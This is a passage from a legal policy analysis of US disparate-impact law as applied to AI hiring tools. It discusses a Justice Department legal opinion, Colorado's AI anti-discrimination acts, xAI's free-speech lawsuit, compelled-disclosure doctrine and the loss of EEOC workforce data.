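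Defenders of disparate-impact law can also reply that it does not impose liability for disparities alone. An employer can keep a valid test, however large the gap in results, unless it refuses an equally good alternative with less impact. Title VII also does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and an employer that uses quotas to avoid a disparate-impact suit risks a suit for intentional discrimination. New Haven lost such a suit in the Supreme Court after it discarded the results of a fire department exam.

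The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the New Haven case proves its point, because the city acted on race without strong evidence that it would have been liable. It also argues that the business defence is too hard to use in practice. The EEOC's guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation for a test validation study, depending on the type of study. This is a reasonable complaint about the guidelines, but simpler guidelines would address it without changing the meaning of the statute.

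The opinion accepts that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less racial impact. But to avoid that liability, an employer has to compare how its options affect each race and choose accordingly, which is close to the conduct the opinion treats as discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel could reply that refusing such an alternative is evidence of a discriminatory motive. That may justify liability for refusing, but it does not explain why an employer that accepts the alternative because of its racial impact would avoid liability.

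It is unclear how far these replies would have protected Colorado's 2024 act. The act covered only "unlawful" disparities, so it arguably required companies to prevent only what the law already forbade. But its duty of care applied before anyone had proved a disparity unlawful, so a cautious company might have removed lawful disparities too. The 2026 act contains neither the duty nor the diversity exemption, so the Justice Department's objections largely do not apply to it.

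### Whom the opinion binds

The executive branch has long treated the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as binding. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, requested this one in February 2026, and the commission will probably follow it. The opinion does not bind courts, states or private claimants. An employer may cite it in its defence, and a judge may find it persuasive or ignore it.

Applicants can therefore still bring federal disparate-impact claims. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but if it declines to act, they can go to court themselves. They will not have the help of the agency's investigators, which is a serious loss when the employer and vendor hold all the data.

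The opinion does not cover age claims, including the main federal claim in *Mobley*, because the Constitution restricts distinctions by age less strictly than distinctions by race.

State laws on unequal results, including those in Colorado, California and Illinois, also remain in force. A Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution forbids most disparate-impact liability would apply to these laws too, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds states. A ruling that only reinterpreted Title VII would not affect them. The Justice Department has already invoked the Fourteenth Amendment against one state.

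### Free speech and compelled disclosure

xAI's lawsuit is mainly about free speech. The company argues that developing an AI model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It follows, in xAI's view, that Colorado may not make it change Grok's training, instructions and answers to suit the state's ideas about fairness. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), accuses the state of making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

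xAI adds that the 2024 act was too vague and improperly regulated business outside Colorado. It also complains that the act contained no findings that algorithmic discrimination exists, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). That description of the text is accurate. Legislators do not normally need to record such findings, but they would help the state if a court decided that the act restricted speech and demanded a strong justification.

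A hiring score is a weak example of protected speech. If the chain rejects a woman because its tool ranked her 210th, the ranking is part of the decision not to hire her. The Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, not speech, even if it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. But in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the court ruled that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. A chatbot's answer to a political question is arguably closer to a website than a ranking of job applicants is, so a court could protect Grok's conversations and still let states regulate hiring tools.

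The lawsuit also threatens disclosure rules. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, by Barnes & Thornburg, reports that xAI objects to the 2024 act's disclosure requirements as compelled speech. A state that replaces a duty of care with disclosure is still subject to the First Amendment.

Colorado's change to disclosure probably improves the law's chances against the constitutional objections. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American courts have been fairly lenient towards laws that make businesses give customers factual, uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the burden is not excessive. Courts disagree about how far that leniency extends beyond advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend it to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded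 services, including abortion.

A notice that software ranked an application gives a plain fact about how the employer handled it. The 2024 act's public statement on managing the risks of algorithmic discrimination is more open to constitutional challenge, because a company may dispute the idea of discrimination it has to write about. A published impact ratio falls between the two, because the number is a fact but an employer could object that a law calling the calculation a "bias audit" makes it accuse itself. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring selection rates under a neutral name and letting employers add their own explanation.

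### The federal data that both approaches need

The federal government is also withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement by changing its own rules. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, gave such enforcement low priority. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, in December 2025 to carry out the order.

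The EEOC plans to rescind the selection guidelines and stop collecting yearly workforce reports from larger employers. These changes would affect hiring more directly, but the agency had not made either by early December.

If the guidelines were rescinded, anyone could still calculate an impact ratio. New York City's rules define the calculation for its own audits, and courts can use other statistical tests. The greater loss would be the guidelines' record-keeping rules, because employers would have less reason to record who applied if they no longer expected agencies to hold missing data against them.

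The workforce reports count existing employees by sex, race or ethnicity, and job type. They leave out rejected applicants, but they help people decide which employers to examine. If women hold 45% of management jobs at most retail chains in a region and 20% at one of them, a regulator has reason to ask how that chain selects its managers. Once the reports end, the regulator might have to wait for a complaint from an applicant who does not know about the disparity. Claimants would also lose evidence like the reports that Workday had to hand over in *Mobley*.

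Losing workforce reports would also weaken disclosure laws, because readers can use the reports to check what employers publish. A reader could be suspicious of a chain that posted a ratio of 0.95 for women while its management became steadily more male. Without the reports, the reader could rely only on the auditor the chain chose.

The Office of Legal Counsel would see a benefit in employers collecting less data on their results by group. It argues that employers cannot know whether the guidelines apply to them until they study those results, and that this brings race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice. But its own reading of Title VII also depends on such data, because it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, including in cases that allege a company-wide pattern. If employers stop keeping the records, those cases will become harder to prove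 too.

States could require employers to keep the records, as California does for data from automated decision systems. Colorado's new act requires employers to keep for three years only the records they need to show that they complied, such as software versions and change logs. An employer could satisfy that rule without recording any applicant's sex or race.
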